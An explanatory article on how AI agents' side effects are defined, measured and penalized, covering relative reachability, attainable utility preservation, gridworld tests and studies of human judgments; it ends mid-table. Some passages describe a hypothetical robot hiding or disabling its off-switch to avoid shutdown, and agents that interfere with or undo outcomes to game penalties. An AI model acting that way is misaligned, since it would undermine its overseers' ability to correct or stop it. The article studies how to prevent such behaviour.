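# How People Judge the Side Effects of AI Agents: Reversibility, Severity and Ownership

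## What a side effect is and how people's judgments of it are measured

An AI agent is a robot or program that acts to bring about an outcome someone wants, such as a tidy room or an answered email. It usually changes other things along the way, and AI safety researchers call these extra changes side effects. People don't mind some side effects but resent others, and an engineer who wants an agent to avoid the resented ones needs to know how they differ from the rest.

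A user might tell a household robot to push a box across a room as quickly as it can. The straight path runs over a rug, and the box will probably leave dirt on it. Next to the path is a low table with two identical mugs, one belonging to the user and one that a neighbour left behind. A dead leaf has blown onto the floor. The robot may dirty the rug, break the user's mug or the neighbour's, or crush the leaf, and still get the box across the room.

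The box and the rug come from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), in which a robot dirties the rug because its designers didn't think to include rugs in its model of the task. The breakable object comes from an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which imagines a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, nothing else in the room affects its reward, so it will smash the vase to save a second. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still damage the walls, the electrical sockets or anything else nobody listed. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the room already reflects what the people living there want.

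### What counts as a side effect

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the most widely used definition of negative side effects. They are undesired effects that occur "in addition to the agent's intended effects" when the agent operates in the open world, outside the conditions its designers tested. A side effect is any change the agent causes beyond the outcome someone asked for, and it is negative when somebody affected does not want it. Crushing a leaf, for example, is a negative side effect only if somebody wanted the leaf. Amodei and colleagues made the same point by treating side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, or harms to other people. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

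Side effects are distinct from task failures, such as a robot stalling halfway across the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failures from their subject, although their taxonomy allows for side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task. Their 2022 paper covers only side effects that leave the task achievable. These are also harder to catch at design time, because people have no reason to check the rug when the box arrives on schedule.

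Deliberate harm is not a side effect either. If the user orders the robot to smash the neighbour's mug, the smashed mug is the intended effect, and if an attacker takes over the robot, the damage is the attacker's aim. The physical event can be identical in all these cases, so an observer cannot classify the damage from the shards alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with a vase and an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but an agent crossing a room can avoid breaking the vase, while an agent making an omelette has to break the eggs. Harms are often harder to classify in software. Ashton (2022) argues that working out which ones are true side effects helps explain why an algorithm's behaviour is going wrong.

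An agent with the right goal can still cause side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The users wanted the cars to avoid hitting things, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles a gull into leaving.

### The agent's task as a Markov decision process

Most technical work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

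- a set of states, each a full description of the room at one moment (where the robot and the box are, whether the rug is clean, whether each mug is whole);
- a set of actions, such as a step in any direction or doing nothing;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward, a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state;
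- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. An optimal policy is one that yields the most discounted reward on average.

Suppose delivery earns 20 points, each move costs 1, and standing still costs nothing. (The discount can wait.) The path over the rug takes six moves and the way round takes ten, so the totals are 14 and 10, and the optimal policy dirties the rug. The usual remedy is to subtract an impact penalty. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

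$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state with which to compare the actual one, $d$ is a measure of how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference weighs. Say that $d$ comes to 1 for a dirty rug and 0.5 for a moved box, and that the robot pays for each change once. The straight path is now worth $14 - 1.5\beta$ and the detour $10 - 0.5\beta$. Above $\beta = 4$ the detour wins. Above $\beta = 20$ the detour is worth less than nothing, and the robot does best to leave the box alone. The formula charges for the requested change along with the unrequested one, and it relies on the task reward being large enough to cover the first and too small to excuse the second.

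Everything then depends on $d$. If the state description includes only where the mugs are and whether they are whole, it leaves out the fact that one of them belongs to the neighbour. A designer who wants ownership to count has to add it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues model the side effect directly instead of measuring a distance between states. They define a function $N$ that takes the agent's whole trajectory (its sequence of states and actions) and the environment, and returns the probability of a negative side effect. If the box marks the rug on one crossing in five, $N$ is 0.2 for that path. A second function sets the penalty using a parameter for the user's tolerance, but the model has no parameter for the tolerance of other people, such as the neighbour.

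### Four features that come apart

An effect is reversible if some available sequence of actions restores the earlier state. Reversibility becomes a matter of degree once time and money count. Saisubramanian and colleagues class a broken vase as irreversible whatever the agent's skills, and marks on a wall as reversible, because someone can repaint the wall even if the robot can't. Severity is how bad people rate the effect as being for those affected, rather than the number of objects changed. Cost of repair is the time, money or effort needed to restore the thing or make up for its loss. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI agents, mentions the related possibility of defining a side effect by the cost of returning to the earlier state. Ownership is whose property the agent has touched.

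| Effect | Can anyone undo it? | Severity (a guess) | Cost of repair | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty rug | Yes | Mild | An hour of scrubbing | The user's |
| User's mug broken | No | Mild | A new mug | The user's |
| Neighbour's mug broken | No | Mild, perhaps worse | A new mug and an apology | The neighbour's |
| Leaf crushed | No | None | None | Nobody's |
| Private letter leaked | No | Grave | No sum restores secrecy | The user's, or a correspondent's |

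The last row assumes that the robot also has a camera and, while steering round the table, uploads a picture of a letter lying open there. Almost nothing has changed physically, but the people who have read the letter cannot unread it, and its owner may never forgive the robot's maker. The leaf is equally impossible to restore, but nobody cares about it, so a rule based only on reversibility would put the leaf and the letter in the same class. A reversible effect can also cost more than an irreversible one, since cleaning an antique rug may cost more than replacing a dozen mugs.

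The two mugs are useful because they differ only in who owns them. The taxonomy in Saisubramanian and colleagues has seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the agent could have avoided the effect, but not ownership or cost of repair. Amodei and colleagues touched on ownership in their example of a cleaning robot, which should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones because a phone probably belongs to somebody. They used the example to illustrate a different problem, how an agent can manage with little human feedback.

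### What people are judging

Suppose a robot has dirtied a rug. A severity rating measures how bad the user thinks the stain is, while tolerance is whether the user would put up with it and keep using the robot. The two can differ for the same stain, because tolerance also depends on the alternative. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if the route that keeps the rug clean takes ten times as long, the user may prefer some dirt. Trust concerns what the user expects of the robot from now on. The wish to approve means wanting the robot to ask before it acts, and a person can want this without thinking that anything has gone wrong.

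In Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's (2012) model of blame, people who judge an unintentional event consider whether the agent should have prevented it and whether it could have. They may therefore blame a robot less for serious damage that no robot could have foreseen than for trivial damage that it should have avoided. Blame also depends on who acted. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, summarized in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a human, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Participants blamed the robot less than the other two even though the pollution was the same in each version, so severity cannot explain the difference. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes in its review of earlier work that blame and payment are separate questions. A user may blame nobody for a neighbour's broken mug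 and still think that somebody owes the neighbour a new one.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that these reactions do not always change together. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales. When it drafted and sent an email to a professor, the average ratings were 3.70 for success, 3.10 for trust and 4.65 for wanting the agent to ask first. When it checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, they were 4.80 for success, 3.80 for trust and 2.40 for wanting it to ask first. Trust was therefore 0.70 points lower for the email, while the wish to be asked first was 2.25 points higher. Ratings of how much supervision the agent needed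 did not differ significantly across the five tasks.

The supervision ratings alone would suggest that the students saw little difference between the email and the rest, while the approval ratings alone might make the email look like a disaster, even though most of the students thought its content adequate or good. None of these scales measures tolerance of a side effect, because sending the email was the task the students had given the agent.

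People's behavior can also diverge from their ratings. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 40 people each arrived at a friend's house for lunch and found only the friend's robot. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for the others it misread their choices and drove the wrong way. It then asked them to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it supplied. People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy but complied just as readily. Compliance may have been too high for a difference to show, since a University of Hertfordshire press release, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, puts it at 89.4%. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues,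 2015) reports that willingness to comply depended on the nature of the task, for instance on whether its effects could be undone. But willingness to do something at a robot's request may be a poor guide to how the same people would feel if the robot threw away their own letters without being asked.

### Vignettes, surveys and live sessions

In a vignette study, people read a short description of an event and judge it. The researcher can change one detail, such as "your mug" to "your neighbour's mug", and keep the rest of the scene fixed, so that any difference in the answers comes from ownership. No other method isolates a feature so easily. Its weakness is that respondents are judging a loss they have only imagined. The question asked also limits what the answers can show. The respondents in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) read household scenarios of varying risk and ranked four kinds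 of robot, from fully autonomous to fully user-controlled. Their rankings show which robot they would choose, but not how they would rate the damage afterwards.

Surveys cover attitudes or past experience and can show how common a view is. Before their experiment, Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students and found that 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, while 6% preferred to delegate fully. Such figures describe only the people who answered, in this case students at one university, and cannot show what caused their views. Public posts also reflect only the people who write them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) draws on Reddit posts from OpenClaw's first few months, when its users were early adopters who may have written mostly about notable runs. The posts also don't record how well the agent performed, so they can't show whether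 the writer's trust was deserved.

Only a live session puts people in front of an agent that acts, but the stakes are less realistic. Ethics boards won't approve an experiment that puts participants at real risk, and participants know this. In the robot house, 8 of the 40 mentioned the experiment when they explained why they had complied, and Salem and colleagues suspect that the true number was higher. The OpenClaw sessions used invented documents and a test email account. Live tasks also tend to differ in many ways at once. The email was irreversible and reached another person, whereas the students could check the submission advice before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues say that their design cannot show which of these differences produced their result, and they call for an experiment that varies reversibility and outside visibility separately while holding the stakes constant.

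### Four views of what makes a side effect bad

People who design agents and people who study their users have explained in different ways why the mug matters and the leaf does not. One explanation is that a side effect is bad because it closes off options. Relative reachability expresses this as a formula that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Attainable utility, a related measure, treats impact as a change in what the agent could achieve if it had goals other than its task. Others disagree with both approaches and hold that only the people affected can say which side effects matter, so an agent has to learn this from them. A final view is that permission counts as well as outcome, and a user may resent even a useful change because the agent made it without asking.

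## The view that a side effect is bad because it closes off options

Breaking a mug removes everything anyone could later have done with it. The user can't drink from it again, lend it out or give it away. An engineer could penalize an agent for every option it removes, whatever the option is for, without finding out whether the user cares about mugs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) worked this idea out in detail in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of the paper with the vase and the omelette.

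### Why leave human values out

A designer who tries to list every kind of damage an agent must avoid will always leave something out. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compare this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. If the agent computed a penalty for side effects itself as it learned how its surroundings work, the penalty could cover things the designer forgot.

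Preserving options could also protect wishes that nobody has formed yet. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, imagined a vase that somebody will later want for flowers at a dinner party. If a robot leaves the vase whole, the owner can use it if she turns out to want it and throw it away if she turns out to hate it. A robot that breaks the vase has guessed that she won't want it, and nobody can correct the guess if it is wrong. The strongest point in favour of the approach is that it gives even an agent that knows nothing about its user's values a reason to be careful.

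People could instead teach the agent what to avoid, through demonstrations or feedback. Krakovna and colleagues doubted that what the agent learned would carry over reliably to different settings. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, though they had no experiment comparing the two. They also thought designers could combine them. In the interview Krakovna described work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". A rough rule such as "have a low impact" may be easier to capture than everything people want, and an agent that follows it might disappoint its users without causing a catastrophe.

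### From reachability to relative reachability

To turn lost options into a number, we need a measure of how easily the agent can bring about a given state. For two states $x$ and $y$, the reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (It need not equal the discount factor on the task reward.) The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance and the $\max$ picks the best policy. If the agent is already in $y$, then $N$ is 0 and reachability is 1. If it can never get there, $N$ is infinite and reachability is 0. In between, every extra step multiplies the value by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state five steps away has $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

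When $\gamma$ is 1, reachability doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to reach $y$. It is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$, which is either 0 or 1 in a deterministic environment.

The simplest penalty asks how hard it has become to get back to the baseline, for example the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), writes this unreachability measure as

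$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

with $s_t$ for the current state and $s'_t$ for the baseline. If the robot has dirtied the rug and needs five steps to clean it, the penalty is $1 - 0.59 = 0.41$. Without discounting it is 0, because the robot can get the clean rug back eventually. The direction of travel matters too. A robot that catches a falling vase has changed the outcome, but it could still reach the world with the broken vase by dropping it, so the penalty is small or zero. If the designer used an ordinary distance between states instead, saving the vase would cost as much as smashing it.

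The unreachability penalty stops discouraging further damage as soon as anything irreversible happens. Suppose the robot crushes the dead leaf. No policy leads back to the whole leaf, so reachability is 0 and the penalty is 1, its maximum. The robot can now break both mugs and set fire to the rug without increasing the penalty. Discounting doesn't help, because a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0 for every $\gamma$. Krakovna (2018) calls this the "what the hell effect" in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work. It matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. For example, once a robot making an omelette has broken the first egg, the penalty no longer discourages it from burning down the kitchen.

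Relative reachability (RR) fixes this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

For each state $s$, the formula calculates how reachable $s$ is from the baseline minus how reachable it is from the agent's current state. A positive difference is a loss, and the penalty is the average loss over all $|S|$ states, whereas the 2018 version used the sum. The $\max$ replaces negative differences with zero, so the agent can't offset a loss by making another state easier to reach.

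That rule separates relative reachability from empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that destroys one object and puts another in its place. Its empowerment might stay the same, because it can still reach as many states as before, though not the same ones. Relative reachability counts the states it can no longer reach.

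The paper's worked example has two vases, which gives four states: both whole, only the first whole, only the second whole, and both broken. Without discounting, all four are reachable from a baseline in which both vases are whole. Breaking the first vase cuts off the two states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 2/4. If the agent then breaks the second, only one state remains reachable and the penalty rises to 3/4, so breaking the second vase also adds to the penalty, as intended.

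The second broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the first, though. If each vase is either whole or broken, every breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty after $k$ breakages is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The third vase adds 1/8 and the tenth adds less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues had complained that simpler measures penalize one broken vase as much as a hundred, but relative reachability penalizes a hundred only about twice as much as one. The "what the hell effect" is weaker than under those measures, but an agent that has already broken many things still has little reason to spare the next one.

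Discounting adds a penalty for effects that the agent can undo. Suppose only the rug can change, and the robot can dirty it in one step and clean it in five. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clean rug as the baseline, dirtying the rug lowers the reachability of the clean state from 1 to 0.59. The dirty state becomes easier to reach, so it adds nothing to the loss. The average loss over the two states is about 0.2, compared with 0.5 if the robot had no way to clean the rug.

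The measure therefore uses the time needed to undo an effect as a rough proxy for how hard it is to repair, and the designer's choice of $\gamma$ determines how much that time counts. At 0.9, a stain that takes fifty steps to remove counts as almost as bad as a permanent one, because $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.005. At 0.99, the same stain lowers reachability only to about 0.6. The formula doesn't tie $\gamma$ to how much people mind waiting for a clean rug. Krakovna and colleagues also note that a state may be one step away yet expensive to reach, and the measure ignores that expense. A robot that ruined an antique rug would receive almost no penalty if it could replace the rug by placing a single order.

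### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in three small gridworlds, which are rooms made of square cells where the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every state and updates it by trial and error. The penalties, however, were calculated using full knowledge of the room.

In the Box room, from the earlier *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. A separate score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. On that score, the longer path earns 43 points and the shorter one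 earns 35.

The other two rooms each have a conveyor belt. In one, a vase is about to fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. In the other, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a human who will eat it, and the agent has no reason to touch it.

The two alternatives to relative reachability were a distance penalty, which adds up how far the agent and the object are from where they would be in the baseline, and a reset penalty, which depends on how easily the agent can return to the starting state. The table shows whether the agent's score came close to the safe score.

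| Penalty | Baseline | Box | Vase on belt | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Agent does nothing | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance | Agent does nothing | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reset | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

The Box room best shows what relative reachability adds. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can walk round and push it back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box, so the two can never both return to their starting cells. The reset penalty is therefore at its maximum whichever way the box is pushed, and an agent trained with it takes the short path. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more heavily, because that removes every state in which the box is somewhere else. With this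 penalty, the agent scored the full 43 points for any penalty weight $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2, while the rival penalties failed at every weight. The distance penalty fails partly because the room is small. The authors expected it to succeed if the goal were far from the box, since the penalty would then have time to build up.

In the vase task, the agent with the distance penalty and the do-nothing baseline rescued the vase, collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In the sushi task, the results depended mostly on the baseline. Agents whose penalty compared the room with its starting state took the dish away from the diner, because nobody had eaten it yet in the starting state. Even with relative reachability and the better baseline, in a few runs the agent accidentally knocked the sushi off the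 belt while still exploring and then had no reason to put it back.

These results come from three rooms, averaged over five runs in each. Krakovna and colleagues designed the conveyor belt to expose bad incentives in penalties like those of the rivals. They also decided which behaviour counted as safe, and in the interview Krakovna said that she had wanted to check that the measure matched her own intuitions in simple cases. The tests show that the measure can distinguish a stuck box from a movable one where simpler penalties can't, but the researchers did not ask people whether they would care if their own box got stuck.

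### Rewarding the agent for tasks it might get next

Krakovna later told AXRP that the original formula had been "a bit ad hoc". The 2020 paper derives a very similar formula from the idea that side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same room afterwards. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, a broken vase in it wouldn't matter.

Krakovna and colleagues model this as a current task followed by one unknown future task, which starts from whatever state the first task leaves behind. Each possible future task asks the agent to reach one particular state and pays 1 for getting there. While it works on the current task, the agent receives an extra reward:

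$$r_{\text{extra}}(s) = \frac{\beta\, D(s)}{|S|} \sum_{g \in S} R(s; g)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and each $g$ is the goal of one possible future task. The highest reward the agent can expect on that task is the reachability of $g$. The tasks are assumed to be equally likely, so the formula takes a plain average, and $\beta$ sets the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. $D$ is 1 once the current task has ended and $1 - \gamma$ before then, as if the task had that probability of ending at each step. The agent therefore gets more reward when it leaves more states within easy reach.

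By itself, this reward can lead to what the paper calls interference. A human who eats the sushi ends every future task that involves it, so the agent can get more reward by taking the sushi away. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as standing still, for the same length of time. Both agents then set out for the goal of the future task, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the reward is $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$.

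Suppose a goal is two steps away for the reference agent but seven for the real one, because the real agent has left a mess in the way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the real agent earns $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. It would have earned 0.81 if it had left the room alone. The gap of 0.33 is exactly the penalty relative reachability would give that state, before averaging, and the paper concludes that the two methods give the same incentives in a world without chance. An agent that has brought the goal within one step still earns 0.81, because it has to wait for the reference agent. If the human would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent never completes a sushi task, so the real agent earns nothing by rescuing the dish.

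The authors prove that when nothing happens by chance, an agent with no other task can do no better than follow the baseline policy. Chance makes this harder, as in their example of a human who enters the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the human that time or break the vase itself the other nine times, so it needs to know whether the human would break the vase this time. In a simulation, the designer can settle this by fixing the random numbers in advance, but the authors had no method for doing so in the real world.

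Their experiments added rooms in which the agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. A coin disappears when the agent picks it up, so the agent can't complete the task without doing something irreversible. With two boxes, an agent that earned a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no bonus. It lost the bonus when it picked up the first coin, and then pushed the boxes against the walls to save time. The future-task agent caused no side effects. To set $\beta$, the researchers tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent still completed the task.

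With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. Other agents used a small neural network to estimate how easily they could reach any given goal, which prevented most, but not all, of the side effects. With two boxes, where the exact method had prevented every side effect, these agents caused an average of 0.53 per episode, compared with 2 for agents with no bonus. With three boxes, they caused an average of 1.04, compared with 3.

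### What the measure takes for granted

The exact formula requires the agent to know every state and how to get from each one to every other. A room with twenty objects, each either whole or broken, has about a million states and about a trillion ordered pairs of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), cite this quadratic growth as a reason reachability penalties are hard to scale. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a sample of representative states, and giving the agent credit for reaching a state similar to the one it lost, so that a new mug could stand in for a broken one. Somebody then has to decide what counts as similar, and owners may disagree about whether a mug from the same shop is an adequate replacement. While the agent is still learning, it also receives no penalty for cutting off states it hasn't discovered.

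The formula also gives every state equal weight, so a state in which the leaf is whole counts as much as one in which a mug is whole, and the neighbour's mug counts as much as the user's. Krakovna and colleagues proposed weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback. That would probably make the penalty more useful, but it would no longer be independent of human values.

Values also enter through the way states are described. If a state included the position of every air molecule, the robot could never restore the room after crossing it, however careful it was. Krakovna said in the interview that the description should be as coarse as possible while still recording every difference that people care about. It should include a vase's colour, for example, if the owner prefers green to red. But the designer can't apply that rule without knowing what people care about. Naiff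 and Goel make the same point with the example of a machine that nudges the Earth slightly off balance, which shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, the machine's effect is far larger than that of killing every human being.

Krakovna accepted the general conclusion, telling the interviewer that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She still saw some advantage in a separate penalty for impact, since people could inspect that part of the reward and understand its purpose. This is a much weaker claim than the one the approach started with. Keeping options open gives an agent that doesn't know what people value a reason to be cautious, but someone who does know still has to tell it which options to count.

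Relative reachability also counts only what the agent can do. If the user could scrub the rug but the robot can't, the stain counts as permanent. It is more worrying when the user loses an option that the robot keeps. A robot that locks the kitchen and keeps the key has lost almost nothing, since it can still open the door, but the user can't make lunch. A household could lose many options this way before the penalty rose noticeably.

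Krakovna acknowledged in 2018 that some effects may matter to people even though they close off no options. A robot that reads the user's diary and puts it back leaves the room as it was. The penalty is zero unless the description of the state records who has read the diary.

Recent work on language-model agents uses similar ideas. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the text of agents' runs to estimate how much influence they have over their surroundings, but doesn't measure which states they have put out of reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability, an earlier approach, as a penalty for losing access to "desirable states". The 2018 formula isn't limited to desirable states, and a designer who wanted that limit would have to say which states are desirable. The 2026 paper bases its own method on attainable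 utility instead.

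## The view that impact is a change in what can be achieved

A penalty that counts lost states treats a crushed leaf and a broken mug alike, because the count doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Alexander Turner, who worked on side effects as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, started instead by asking why some events feel like a big deal to people. In *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of illustrated blog posts published under the name TurnTrout, he argued that an event matters to someone when it changes how well they can get what they want.

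### Why some events feel like a big deal

In one of the posts, *Deducing Impact* (2019), Turner points out that a traffic jam matters a great deal to a commuter who is late and hardly at all to anyone else. If the sun exploded, nearly all the plans of people on Earth would end, but an alien asleep near another star would lose nothing. Impact also depends on what people expected. If we had grown up expecting the sun to explode, the news that it wouldn't would have a huge impact on us. Because we expect it to keep shining, another day of sunshine has no impact.

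On this view, impact does not depend on how many objects change. Turner imagines somebody rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach, an enormous physical change that would affect nobody's prospects. The leaked letter is the opposite case, a tiny physical change with a grave effect.

Turner divides impact into two kinds. Objective impact matters to nearly any agent in the same position, whatever its goals. The exploding sun is an example, since a person has to be alive to do almost anything. The other kind matters only to agents with particular values. Turner imagines robots that care only about collecting pebbles. They would be devastated if all their pebbles turned into obsidian, while most people wouldn't mind. Objective impact need not affect everybody. A hundred dollars on the pavement helps only the person who finds it, but it would help them whatever they wanted to buy.

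In the household, a kitchen fire comes close to objective impact, because it would disrupt the plans of anyone living there. If the user's mug was a present from a dead parent, most of the loss depends on the user's values, and an engineer couldn't work it out from what agents in general need. The neighbour's mug is a harder case, because breaking it reduces what the neighbour can do but doesn't affect the user's own tea. Turner's account can explain why the user minds only if we add that the user wants the neighbour to keep her mug, or wants to stay on good terms with her.

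Adding wants in this way is easy, perhaps too easy. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post that gives Turner's answer, a reader had trouble seeing how the claim was not a tautology, and Turner agreed that it was one. He thought it worth stating anyway, because almost everyone who had written about impact described it as disruption to an environment and overlooked the aim of leaving people able to get what they want.

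Readers also offered counterexamples. In one, a passenger gives a taxi driver an address, which determines everything the driver does next, although the driver may like all addresses equally. Turner replied that this was not an impact in his sense, because the driver had learned something without becoming better or worse off. Another reader imagined a distant planet where joy and suffering exactly cancel out by the reader's own moral standards. News of its destruction would not change what the reader could do or hope for, but it would still feel like a big deal. Turner answered that it wouldn't feel that way to him, and that readers might have a different emotion in mind from the one he meant.

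That reply makes the theory hard to test, because a critic who reports a different reaction may be describing a different feeling. When he finished the series, Turner said he was 95% confident that the theory describes how people feel impacted. In the comments, he mentioned that his examples had made sense to the 20 or so people he had shown them to, which is much weaker evidence than 95% confidence requires.

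### From ability to a penalty

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) turned the idea into a formula. It considers a designer who will probably get the reward wrong and correct it later. If a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment when the designer notices the mistake, the correction comes too late. The designer doesn't yet know the correct goal, but can give the agent an incentive to keep its ability to pursue other goals about the same.

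The calculation starts with a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the task's own. For each goal $i$, the agent needs two Q-values. The Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The agent compares this with the Q-value of the no-op, written $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing for one step. The size of the difference is how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve that goal. Adding up the differences over all the goals, scaling the sum and subtracting it from the task reward gives

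$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

AUP stands for attainable utility preservation. The penalty is scaled because the size of a reward is arbitrary. A goal that gives a reward of 10 for a clean floor is the same goal as one that gives 1, but the differences it produces are ten times as large. Dividing by the agent's total ability when it does nothing removes that effect, provided the auxiliary rewards are positive. The designer chooses $\lambda$ to set the weight of the penalty.

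Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, serving tea in the user's mug and sweeping the kitchen. If it waits, its Q-values for these goals are 4 and 6, which total 10. It could instead break the mug, or take a key that opens every cupboard and makes both jobs quicker.

| Action | Tea | Sweeping | Penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | Penalty if only losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
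| Break the mug | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Take the key | 5 | 9 | 0.4 | 0 |

Taking the key incurs the same penalty as breaking the mug, because the absolute value ignores the direction of the change. Relative reachability counts only losses, so an agent using it could take the key without penalty. Turner and colleagues treat relative reachability as a special case of their own method, in which each state has one auxiliary goal, to be in that state, and only decreases are penalized.

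The formula penalizes an agent for becoming more capable because designers must remain able to correct it. Suppose a robot predicts that somebody will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so hiding in the factory raises its Q-values above what they would be if it did nothing. A penalty on any change discourages hiding, which a penalty on losses alone would ignore. However, the formula also penalizes gains that people would welcome. If a robot clears a pile of boxes out of the hall, it gets better at both tea and sweeping, and the formula penalizes the improvement even if the user is delighted.

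Actions that the agent can easily undo cost less. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* contains a proof for goals that pay between 0 and 1 at each step. If the agent can get from one state to another and back again, its ability to achieve any such goal differs between the two states by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps in the longer of the two trips. For a rug that takes one step to dirty and five to clean, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 4.1 out of a possible 10. If the robot has no way to clean the rug, the proof gives no limit short of the full 10.

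### Random goals in five small rooms

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five gridworlds. In the first, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, much as in the Box room. In the second, a human paced across the agent's path. The third had an off-switch that would end the episode after two steps unless the agent disabled it. The fourth was the conveyor belt with the vase, where the agent might save the vase and then put it back. In the fifth, a pallet moved towards a human, and the agent was supposed to leave the pallet alone.

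The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 points from a hidden score if it caused the side effect the room tested for. In each trial they used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates, humans or vases. The table shows which agents behaved as well as possible.

| Penalty | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
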